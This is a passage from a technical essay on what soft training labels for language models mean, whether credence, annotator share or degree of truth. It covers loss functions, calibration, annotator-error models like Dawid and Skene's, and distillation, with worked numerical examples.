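# Whether soft training labels for language models express uncertainty, disagreement or partial truth

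## What a soft label is and what a model learns from it

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 used as the right answer for a training example, in place of a hard label, which is exactly 0 or 1. For example, a company that wants a polite chatbot might collect a few thousand replies and label each one for rudeness. A reply's hard label would be 1 (rude) or 0 (not rude), but its soft label could be 0.7. Developers use both kinds of label to train language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and the classifiers that screen or score text. A label of 0.7 has no single agreed meaning. It can be the probability that the reply is rude, the fraction of people who call it rude, or the degree to which the word "rude" applies to it.

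When there are more than two possible answers, the label is a list of numbers. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, define a label over K classes as K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A hard label is the special case in which one class has 1 and every other class has 0, which engineers call "one-hot".

A language model first learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples suited to some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with a desired response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this procedure computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only over the tokens of the response. Each of those tokens is a hard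 label, meaning that it has a target of 1 and every other token in the vocabulary has a target of 0. A developer can use a soft label by asking the model "Is this reply rude?" and setting the targets to 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", or by adding an output that gives a single number and training that number towards 0.7.

### Where soft labels come from

Many soft labels are averaged votes. For *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá marked 436 short texts as sarcastic or not. Each text's soft label is the share of "sarcastic" votes, so it is 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1. The speakers split two to one on 73 texts. The usual alternative is the voted label, the annotators' most frequent answer, which turns 0.667 into 1.

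A single annotator can also supply the probability directly. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to name the most probable class of a small photograph with a probability from 0 to 100, then optionally a second class, and to tick any classes the picture definitely did not show. They did this because votes don't record how confident each annotator is. If every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, they all vote for the first, so averaging their votes gives that class a 1, while averaging their confidences gives it 0.51. But if an annotator gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers have to pick an arbitrary rule for spreading the remaining 10% across the other classes.

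Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did not ask annotators for numbers, reasoning that people are poor at giving them. Instead, annotators looked at handwritten digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers converted these answers to numbers in two ways, counting "unsure" either as much as "yes" or half as much. If someone answers "yes" to 1 and "unsure" to 7, the first method gives each digit 0.5, and the second gives 0.67 for the 1 and 0.33 for the 7.

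Other soft labels come from a machine. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the output of a "teacher", usually a larger one. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a picture with the hard label "cat", to which a teacher might assign 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. For language models, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the student learns to match the teacher's distribution over all possible next tokens. Developers often flatten that distribution first by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" above 1. At temperature 2, for example, a teacher's 0.84 becomes a target of 0.70. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a developer who can obtain only the teacher's text, as is usual with commercial models, has no soft targets. Each token the teacher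 produced then serves as a one-hot label, and distillation becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Soft targets don't have to sum to 1. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) investigates whether a student picks up a preference that researchers implanted in its teacher, and one variant of its training keeps only the probabilities of the teacher's most likely tokens, without rescaling them.

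Label smoothing produces soft labels without a person or a teacher model. It mixes a fixed amount of the uniform distribution into every hard label. With two classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, every 1 becomes 0.95 and every 0 becomes 0.05. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, point out that the amount is the same for every item in the dataset, however much annotators disagree about it. The smoothed 0.95 therefore carries no more information about an item than the original 1 did.

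Finally, a soft label can be made from rescaled ratings. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three annotators mark the emotions in each sentence of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and rate the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 10. They divided the ratings by ten and, in one version of their labels, used them to weight the votes. The resulting number combines how many annotators found an emotion with how intense they found it. If the weighted votes of two annotators are averaged, the result is 0.5 both when one rates fear at 10 and the other finds none, and when both rate it at 5.

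### Three readings of 0.7

Suppose that the statement "this reply is rude" has the label 0.7. Here are three ways in which that could have come about.

In the case of the *unknown word*, the reply contains a slang term the labeller has never seen. The term is either a crude insult or a harmless greeting, and the labeller could find out which from a good dictionary. Judging by similar words, the labeller puts the chance of an insult at 70%. The 0.7 is a credence, a degree of belief that a claim with a definite answer is true.

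In the *split vote*, all ten annotators understand every word of the reply, but seven call it rude and three do not. The 0.7 is an annotator share, the fraction of annotators who gave the item a particular label.

Everyone again understands the words in the *borderline reply*, which is curt but not insulting. All ten readers agree that it is somewhat rude, rather more than halfway. "Rude" is a vague term, and it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply to this reply. The 0.7 is a degree of truth, which measures how far a claim is true on a scale from 0 to 1, even when all the relevant facts are known.

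Averaged votes are naturally read as the share of people who chose a label, stated confidence as credence, and intensity ratings as the degree to which the label applies. But the method of collection does not fix the meaning. A person who enters "70" in a box for confidence may be describing a borderline case rather than their own uncertainty.

### Why all three train the same output

Two loss functions do most of the work in this field. Write p for the model's output and y for the target. Squared error is

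$$(p-y)^2,$$

and its average over a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score. Cross-entropy is

$$-\left[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right].$$

When y is 1, cross-entropy reduces to −ln p. This is about 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.30 for an output of 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Now let the same input occur many times in the training data with targets Y that may vary from one occurrence to the next, and let m be their average, the conditional mean of the target given the input. For squared error,

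$$E\left[(p-Y)^2\right]=(p-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance does not depend on p, so the best output is p = m. Cross-entropy contains Y only as a multiplier, so its average is the same expression with m in place of y. The derivative of that average with respect to p is

$$\frac{p-m}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative below m, zero at m and positive above it. The best output is again m.

Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, proved this for targets anywhere between 0 and 1, not only for zeros and ones. In their example, 90 of 100 patients with the same symptom have a disease, and a model trained on the 100 hard labels learns to predict 0.9. The result assumes a model flexible enough to produce the mean for every input. A less flexible model gets as close to the means as it can, measured by the same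 loss, and Miller and colleagues showed that it reaches the same fit whether it trains on the individual targets or their averages. A language model therefore learns the same thing from ten copies of a question, seven with the answer "yes" and three with "no", as from one copy with a soft label of 0.7.

The model therefore learns to output 0.7 in all three cases of the rude reply, because the targets average 0.7 in each. For the unknown word, the targets are either the stored credence of 0.7 or, once somebody has looked up a hundred such words, seventy ones and thirty zeros. For the split vote, they are seven ones and three zeros, or their average. For the borderline reply, the target is always 0.7. The training steps are also the same on average, because the derivative above depends on the targets only through their mean, m. Training on separate zeros and ones only makes the individual steps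 noisier.

Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error, give the same best output for a split vote as for a borderline reply with the same average label. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) showed that the conditional mean is the best prediction for every loss in this family and, under mild conditions, for no loss outside it. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) lists cross-entropy in the same family. Miller and colleagues mention the fourth power of the error as a loss for which the mean is not the best prediction. With seven ones and three zeros, its best output is about 0.57, whereas with a constant target of 0.7 its best output is 0.7. For absolute error, the best outputs are 1 and 0.7. Either loss would therefore separate the split vote from the borderline reply, if the developer had kept the individual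 votes.

People who want probabilities have good reason to avoid such losses. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what then happens. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who reports 0.9 expects 0.25. Absolute error is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for exaggerating to 1. Squared error and cross-entropy reward accurate reports of credence because the forecast that minimizes them is the average label,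 and for the same reason that forecast doesn't depend on what produced the average.

When a model is trained with cross-entropy against a soft label, its training curve stays above zero even if the model is exactly right. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard identity that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the label (a measure of how spread out it is) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when output and label coincide. For a label of 0.7, the entropy is about 0.61, and the loss cannot go lower than that. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match, whichever direction it is taken in, so the paper is mistaken in saying that the divergence from output to label would have its minimum at a single class. The two directions favor different outputs only when the model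 cannot match the label.

### Where the three cases come apart

The cases differ in the error that remains after the model has learned all it can. Squared error has two parts, (p − m)² and the variance of whatever the output is scored against, and training removes only the first. If the output is scored against a single outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

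| Case | What one scores against | Best output | Lowest average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown word | 1 or 0, after looking up the word | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Split vote | The yes or no of one reader picked at random | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Borderline reply | The degree of truth, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

For the unknown word, the error is an average over many such replies, 70% of which turn out to contain an insult. The model's error is 0.09 on each of those and 0.49 on each of the others. This average is the lowest the model can reach without a dictionary entry for the word. With the entry, it can answer 1 or 0 and bring the error to zero. A dictionary would not reduce the error on the split vote, but knowing the reader's name might, if the same seven people always take offence at this sort of reply. For the borderline reply, the true value is itself 0.7, so the model's answer of 0.7 has zero error.

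A researcher can easily remove or create the floor of 0.21 by accident. If a spreadsheet holds only the number 0.7, a model can reach zero squared error against it in all three cases. If the ten readers of the borderline reply have to choose between "yes" and "no", their answers become ones and zeros, and a seven-to-three split brings back the floor of 0.21. The researcher has to decide what counts as the outcome before computing the error, and that decision already assumes an interpretation of the label.

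### Calibration

Calibration, the property most often claimed for models that output numbers between 0 and 1, depends on the same decision. A model is calibrated if its scores match the average of the quantity they represent, so that among items scored 0.7, that quantity averages 0.7. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it should rain on roughly 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

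The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here n is the number of predictions and n_b is the number in bin b. Pavlovic calculates ECE for nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads, using five bins of equal width. The top bin holds three predictions with confidences of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.83, which average 0.867. Two of the three are correct, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.2. The bin holds a third of the predictions, so it contributes a third of that gap, or 0.067. The other two occupied bins add 0.028 and 0.010, for an ECE of about 0.104.

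A model can have a low ECE and still be nearly useless. If seven pictures in ten show cats, a model that answers "cat, 0.7" every time has an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. A model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, researchers often report the Brier score alongside ECE.

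Calculating the accuracy in the formula requires a correct label for every item. The dictionary supplies one for the unknown word. The split vote has one only if somebody turns the vote into a single answer, and the borderline reply has none, so researchers have proposed other measures for such data.

### "Epistemic" and "aleatoric" for the same number

Machine-learning papers have standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can in principle be reduced. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two examples. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric because no further information about an ordinary toss will help predict the result. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure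 whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it.

Singh and colleagues say that data on which annotators persistently disagree has "genuine epistemic uncertainty", while Tao and colleagues call disagreement among annotators "irreducible aleatoric uncertainty inherent to the task". Both groups ran experiments on the same two datasets: CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people classified each small photograph, and ChaosNLI, in which a hundred people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Both also conclude that the distribution of votes is the correct target. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also calls annotator disagreement aleatoric, and uses it as the training signal for the aleatoric part of its model's uncertainty.

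By Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definitions, "aleatoric" is the better word for these data if the model sees only the picture or the sentences. But *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that reducibility depends on what one defines as knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that classes that overlap on one feature can become perfectly separable when a second is added, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. In the split vote, the reader's identity could be such a feature, and whether the 0.7 is aleatoric would then depend on whether the developer records who voted.

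Jimoh and colleagues say that their soft labels for sarcasm in Yorùbá preserve uncertainty, but each of their three annotators could have been entirely confident. When the researchers questioned them afterwards, they found that all three had noticed the same signs of sarcasm but differed in how much they required before calling a text sarcastic. One marked 46% of the texts as sarcastic and another 31%.

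Neither "epistemic" nor "aleatoric" describes the borderline reply, because the readers know all there is to know about it, agree about it, and are not waiting on a chance event. Pavlovic and colleagues, however, list vagueness as a source of human uncertainty, alongside blurred images and differences in background knowledge. Singh and colleagues at one point attribute disagreement to "true ambiguity in the concept being labeled", which is hard to reconcile with calling it epistemic. A model trained on any of these labels would still output 0.7.

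## Reading the label as credence

Under the credence reading, every item has a definite correct answer, and the soft label is the probability that the answer is 1. But most soft labels come from votes, and researchers often treat the share of votes as this probability. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), for example, collects 1,000 labels from paid online workers for each of 180 sentence pairs and uses the proportion of workers who chose a label as that label's probability.

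This formula is wrong if each pair has a correct answer that the workers were trying to find. The probability also depends on how often the workers are right and whether they tend to be wrong on the same pairs.

### The noisy-annotator model

The usual way of turning votes into credences comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual doctors make mistakes when recording facts about patients, even where nobody knows the true answer. Its model treats the correct answer as hidden and each annotator's label as a noisy measurement of it.

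To apply the model to rude replies, one needs the prevalence π, which is the fraction of replies that are in fact rude. One also needs a "confusion matrix" for each annotator, a table of how often that person gives each label to replies of each true kind. A cautious annotator might pass 95% of the polite replies but catch only 60% of the rude ones. Finally, the model assumes that annotators err independently: once the true answer is fixed, one person's label carries no information about another's. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a reply is rude:

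$$\frac{P(\text{rude}\mid\text{labels})}{P(\text{not rude}\mid\text{labels})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_j\frac{P(\text{label}_j\mid\text{rude})}{P(\text{label}_j\mid\text{not rude})}$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which accounting for prevalence and annotator error reverses the vote. Category 1 has a prevalence of 20% and category 2 has 80%. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, so the vote share for category 1 is 0.67. But the first two also give the category 1 label to 40% and 30% of category 2 items, respectively. The third is more reliable and mislabels only 10% of category 1 items. Multiplying the prevalence by the three label probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives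 a credence in category 1 of 0.11.

In practice, researchers don't know the confusion matrices in advance. Dawid and Skene estimated them from the labels alone using expectation–maximization (EM). EM can start by treating the vote shares as provisional credences. It then fills in each annotator's matrix by counting. If an annotator marked a reply "not rude" and the provisional credence that it is rude is 0.7, EM adds 0.7 to their count of rude replies missed and 0.3 to their count of polite replies labeled correctly. The average credence becomes the new estimate of the prevalence. Bayes' rule then gives a new credence for every item, and the cycle repeats until the estimates converge.

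This works without a single known answer because people who are usually right will usually agree with one another. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain that under mild conditions, three annotators who label enough of the same items are sufficient to determine the model, except for which hidden class is which. A crowd that is always right and a crowd that is always wrong produce the same pattern of agreement, so one has to assume that annotators are right more often than not. EM can also settle on a solution that is not the best one, depending on where it starts.

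When the correct answers are known, Dawid and Skene's method is usually right more often than majority voting. Ibrahim and colleagues report results for 800 pairs of texts, where online workers judged whether one text followed from the other. The majority was wrong on 10.3% of the pairs and Dawid and Skene's method on 7.3%. On another set of 108 items, the method reduced the error from 21.3% to 12.0%.

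### What a vote of seven to three is worth

Now suppose that ten annotators vote seven to three that a reply is rude. Before the vote, rude and not rude were equally likely, and each annotator is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true. Every "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and every "no" divides them by 4. Three of the "yes" votes cancel the three "no" votes, leaving

$$4^{7-3}=256.$$

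Odds of 256 to 1 correspond to a credence of about 0.996. If the vote share is still 0.7 but the annotators are right only 60% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the odds are about 5 to 1 and the credence is 0.84.

For a seven-to-three vote to mean a credence of 0.7, the annotators would have to be right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Even then, a unanimous vote of ten would give a credence of only 0.89, rather than the label's 1. The starting odds can also lower the credence. If one reply in a hundred is rude and the annotators are 80% accurate, a seven-to-three vote for "rude" gives odds of 256 to 99, a credence of 0.72.

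If annotators are equally accurate, the credence depends only on the margin between the votes. A vote of 502 to 498 has the same margin as seven to three, so it gives the same 0.996, provided that the model is right. With 1,000 workers who are each right 60% of the time, a split of 700 to 300 would give odds of about 10<sup>70</sup> to 1. If labels are credences, nearly all the labels in a dataset with 1,000 votes per item should be indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

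A split like that is also evidence against the simple model. If 1,000 workers each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the share of correct votes would stay within a few percentage points of 80% on every item and would almost never be as low as 70%. Either some items are harder than others or the workers' errors are not independent.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

Hard items make annotators' errors correlated even if the annotators never speak to each other. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which annotators marking names tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones.

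To see the effect on credence, keep the average accuracy at 80% but let it vary by item. On three quarters of the replies everyone is right 90% of the time, and on the remaining quarter they are guessing. A seven-to-three vote is unusual for an easy reply and common for a hard one, so the vote is itself a sign that the reply is hard. The calculation has to average over both possibilities:

$$\frac{0.75\,(0.9^7\times 0.1^3)+0.25\,(0.5^{10})}{0.75\,(0.1^7\times 0.9^3)+0.25\,(0.5^{10})}\approx 2.5$$

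The credence is now 0.71, compared with 0.996 for annotators with the same average accuracy and independent errors. More votes would not help much with the hard replies, since the extra annotators would be guessing too. If the hard replies are misleading enough that most annotators get them wrong, the credence can drop below one half.

Shared training has a similar effect. Suppose the seven who voted "yes" all learned the task from one trainer and always answer alike. They then count as one annotator against the three independent ones who said "no". At 80% accuracy, the odds of "yes" are 4 × (1/4)³, or 1 to 16, and the credence is 0.06. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by how closely their answers correlate, find one collective answer for each group, and then combine the groups. In a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups, these methods recovered more correct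 labels than the versions that ignored the groups.

After a vote of seven to three, 0.7 could be the right credence, but only for particular combinations of the annotators' accuracy, the label's prevalence and the annotators' shared errors. A dataset that records only the vote share omits most of the information needed to check whether 0.7 is right.

### How well calibrated crowd votes are

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested how far these numbers are off in practice. Using 39 datasets of images and texts labelled by people, they treated the outputs of several vote-combining methods as probabilities and compared them with reference answers. Vote shares were underconfident, meaning that the winning answer was right more often than its share of the vote implied. Their average expected calibration error was about 12 percentage points.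 Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident, giving credences that were too extreme, with a slightly larger average error of 13.6 points.

Singer and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the vote share becomes calibrated as the number of annotators grows only if their average accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if a very large number of independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, the correct answer gets 80% of the votes on every item. The majority is then always right, but the vote share is still 0.8. The result also holds when some annotators' votes count more than others'. Credences from Bayes' rule, by contrast, are perfectly calibrated if the model behind them is true.

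Dawid and Skene's method is overconfident on real data, and likely one reason is that it assumes annotators make independent errors. If annotators share mistakes and the model counts their votes as independent, it will produce 0.996 where 0.71 is right. Singer and colleagues' proofs also assume independent errors and do not show what happens without that assumption.

They tried to correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens them all by a single factor chosen on items with known answers. This more than halved the error of Dawid and Skene's method, to 5.9 points, but reduced the error for vote shares only from 12.0 to 10.6. Averaging the two kinds of output before scaling lowered the error for vote shares to 8.5, and to 1.9 on the six datasets that had both many items and many annotators per item.

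A vote can therefore be turned into a usable credence if there are correct answers to adjust it with. The source of those answers is a problem for some of the 39 datasets. There is a fact about what object a photograph shows, but a reference answer for sentiment or toxicity has to come from more people's judgements. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that an objective true label does not always exist, and give sentiment analysis and the evaluation of art as examples.

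### Labels meant as credences from the start

Researchers can avoid the conversion by asking annotators how sure they are, as Collins and colleagues did with photographs. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) combined each annotator's stated confidence and second-choice label with the disagreement between annotators. They used only tasks they considered objective, and found that classifiers trained on the resulting soft labels performed better and were better calibrated on a test set with hard labels. Testing against hard labels is appropriate for credences because it can show whether they are too high or too low.

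The largest effort to collect probabilities for sentences concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a "hypothesis" follows from a "premise", contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is called neutral. *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaced these three classes with a probability. Given the premise that a man is singing into a microphone, people put the chance that he is performing on stage at 84%, and the chance that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%. Both pairs had previously been labelled neutral. The researchers collected such estimates for 61,597 pairs, averaged two or three people's answers for each, and trained a model on the averages with cross-entropy.

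These labels seem to express pure credence, since the man either is on a stage or is not, though their values also depend on how they were collected. Annotators moved a slider with 10,000 steps, and a formula converted its position into a probability, with finer gradations near 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues adjusted the formula after trial runs and used different versions for the upper and lower halves of the scale, because people gave much lower values to some events that were only slightly less likely. For the neutral pairs, which make up most of the data, there is no record of whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody can check whether the estimates are calibrated. The model's scores instead measure agreement with people. On held-out pairs, its outputs correlated at 0.68 with the original averages, compared with 0.70 for a fresh set of human estimates.

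Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, object to putting all neutral pairs on one scale. An annotator may see no strong reason to accept or reject the hypothesis, or strong reasons for both, and in either case the label could fall near the middle. One of their examples depends on whether two people in an embrace are facing the same way. They are if one is hugging the other from behind, but not in an ordinary hug.

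A defender of credences can reply that a probability isn't meant to record the reasons for it. This reply works if the annotators are all unsure about the same scene, but not if they interpret the sentence differently. In that case they are answering different questions, and the average of their answers need not be anyone's credence in anything. For example, if one annotator is sure of "yes" and another is sure of "no", the average is 0.5 although neither is in doubt.

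### Teacher outputs as credences

Estimates from people are expensive, so developers also take them from other models. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, asked several language models for the probability of a statement given some context, and for their reasoning. If the estimates were close together, the researchers kept them. If not, another language model rated each piece of reasoning from 0 to 1, and estimates with better-rated reasoning received more weight. For example, if estimates of 0.2 and 0.9 have ratings of 0.4 and 0.8, and weights are proportional to the square of the rating, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined estimate is 0.76.

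Wang and colleagues train the student to match a distribution rather than the combined number itself. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, each with its own token, and spread every estimate over the nearby bins in a bell shape. The student's final answer is the average of the bin values, weighted by the probability it gives each one. Its answers can therefore be finer than those of a model that writes out its confidence, which tends to repeat a few round numbers. The student outperformed earlier methods across the researchers' tests, which included ranking statements by plausibility and supporting decisions. But imitating the teachers does not correct a bias they share, so if they all put 0.9 on statements that are true 70% of the time, the student learns to do the same.

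The case for calling the targets credences is weaker in ordinary distillation. Raising the temperature might turn a teacher's 0.84 into 0.70. Even if the 0.84 was a credence, the 0.70 is not, because the developer chose the temperature to make training work better, not to match how often the teacher is right. Singer and colleagues' temperature scaling uses the same formula but fits the temperature using known answers, so there is more reason to read its output as a probability of being correct.

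### Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

Soft labels are also hard to read as credence when the teacher is a language model, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens, and its probability of writing "yes" need not be the probability that yes is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three things that a distribution over answers could be meant to represent, and uses the example of a biased coin to show that they differ.

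Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate text should output "heads" as often as writers do in that context, which may be 80% of the time if people like writing "heads". A model trained to give the best response should always output "heads", since no other policy guesses right more often. Neither model outputs "heads" with the coin's probability of 0.6. Text can also misrepresent the world in less obvious ways. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean towards green when describing bananas, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

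Pretraining on large amounts of text teaches a chatbot the distribution of words, but fine-tuning on good answers and rewarding good responses both push it towards the single best answer. Many researchers have measured the token probabilities of fine-tuned models, found them higher than the rate of correct answers, and concluded that the models are overconfident. Wagner and Abend call this conclusion a category error. If a model's best guess at somebody's birthday has a 50% chance of being right, it should still give that date every time, so the probability of those words should be near 1.

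They argue that a developer who wants event probabilities should have the model state them, as numbers or in phrases such as "probably". Accuracy and honesty then no longer conflict, because the accurate answer to "How likely is heads?" is 60%. They concede that listing options with their probabilities becomes unwieldy for long outputs, and that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, although they cite evidence that these are better than token probabilities. In their view, these are shortcomings of the models that further training can reduce, whereas token probabilities are aimed at the wrong target.

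The argument is persuasive for general-purpose chatbots, but it does not rule out reading a token probability as a credence. Wagner and Abend make an exception for a model trained specifically to estimate probabilities, and training on soft labels can be training of this kind. Whether the model learns a credence depends on how the labels were made. If 70 of a hundred replies are insults, and a labeller looks up the slang before giving each reply a hard label, the model learns a credence of 0.7. If the labeller instead gives the same replies hard labels by best guess, without a dictionary, all hundred labels are "yes" and the model learns 1, which is not a credence.

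### Rewarding accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule can train the stated probabilities that Wagner and Abend recommend. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's outputs and makes highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so the model is not penalized for habitually writing "100%".

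To change this, a developer can have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract the squared error of that confidence. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence to state is q = p. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. The p² term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

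Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty from cross-entropy is also strictly proper, but if a developer replaced the squared error with it and kept the reward for correctness, a model could sometimes do better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

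The method requires a value of c for every answer. This value is available for a mathematics problem with a known solution, or for a forecast once the outcome is known. If a developer replaces c with an annotator share of 0.7, the calculation still works and the best value of q is 0.7. But the model has then learned to predict the vote share, and it would be a mistake to call that number the model's confidence unless the vote share was already a credence.

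### What is the unknown fact about a joke?

Suppose seven in ten annotators say yes when asked whether a joke is offensive. Reading the 0.7 as a credence requires naming the fact they are uncertain about. That fact was a dictionary entry for the slang word, but there are several candidates for the joke, and each changes the question.

The question could be about people, such as whether most adults in some country would call the joke offensive. That has a definite answer, which a large survey could find. If the ten annotators are a random sample of those adults, and every level of support was equally likely beforehand, a vote of seven to three gives a credence of 0.89 that a majority would call the joke offensive. The 0.7 is instead an estimate of the share of adults who would.

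The label could instead express credence about a ruling. A company may have a written policy on offensive jokes and a panel that decides disputed cases. Annotators can then be right or wrong about what the panel will decide, so the noisy-annotator model applies, and later rulings can show whether their credences were calibrated. This is a sensible way to run a moderation system, but the rulings settle only what the company will treat as offensive, so someone can know how the panel ruled and still think it misjudged the joke.

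There could also be a hidden fact about the word itself. Epistemicists think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. If they are right, the label could in principle be read as credence, but we still wouldn't have a single correct label to train on or test against.

Dawid and Skene's method estimates annotators' accuracy without using the correct answers, so its results don't show when a question has no correct answer. Suppose seven annotators object to every joke about religion, three object to none, and all ten agree about everything else. The method would probably estimate that the seven are almost always right and that the three miss most of the offensive jokes. The credence that a joke about religion is offensive then comes out close to 1. The estimated accuracy is agreement with a hidden class that the method constructs from the votes, so the minority's different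 standard is counted as a high error rate. The same would happen to the stricter annotators of sarcasm in Yorùbá.

We should therefore ask what an annotator could learn that would move the label to 0 or 1. For a joke in an unfamiliar dialect, a translation might do it, in which case part of the 0.7 is ordinary ignorance. But if the annotators understand the joke, know who told it, to whom and why, and still split seven to three, more information of that kind is unlikely to settle the matter.

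## Reading the label as the share of annotators

A label of 0.7 for whether a joke is offensive can simply mean that seven in ten annotators call it offensive. This reading doesn't require a hidden fact about the joke. A model that outputs 0.7 is predicting how a group of people would answer, and anyone can check the prediction by asking more people from that group. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which compares panels of language models with human annotators, contrasts predicting the distribution of votes with Dawid and Skene's method, which tries to recover one true label from the votes.

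### From noise to "human label variation"

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 online workers rate each pair. The workers moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

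If every pair has one right rating and people's errors scatter around it, the ratings should form a single bell curve. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of several to each pair's ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. For most pairs they found no difference, but where there was one, the mixture nearly always predicted better, which means that people had split into groups and that other people split the same way. Each rating was already something like a credence, and workers differed in how likely they found the same sentence. A label that gives one number for everybody therefore omits this disagreement, even if it allows for uncertainty.

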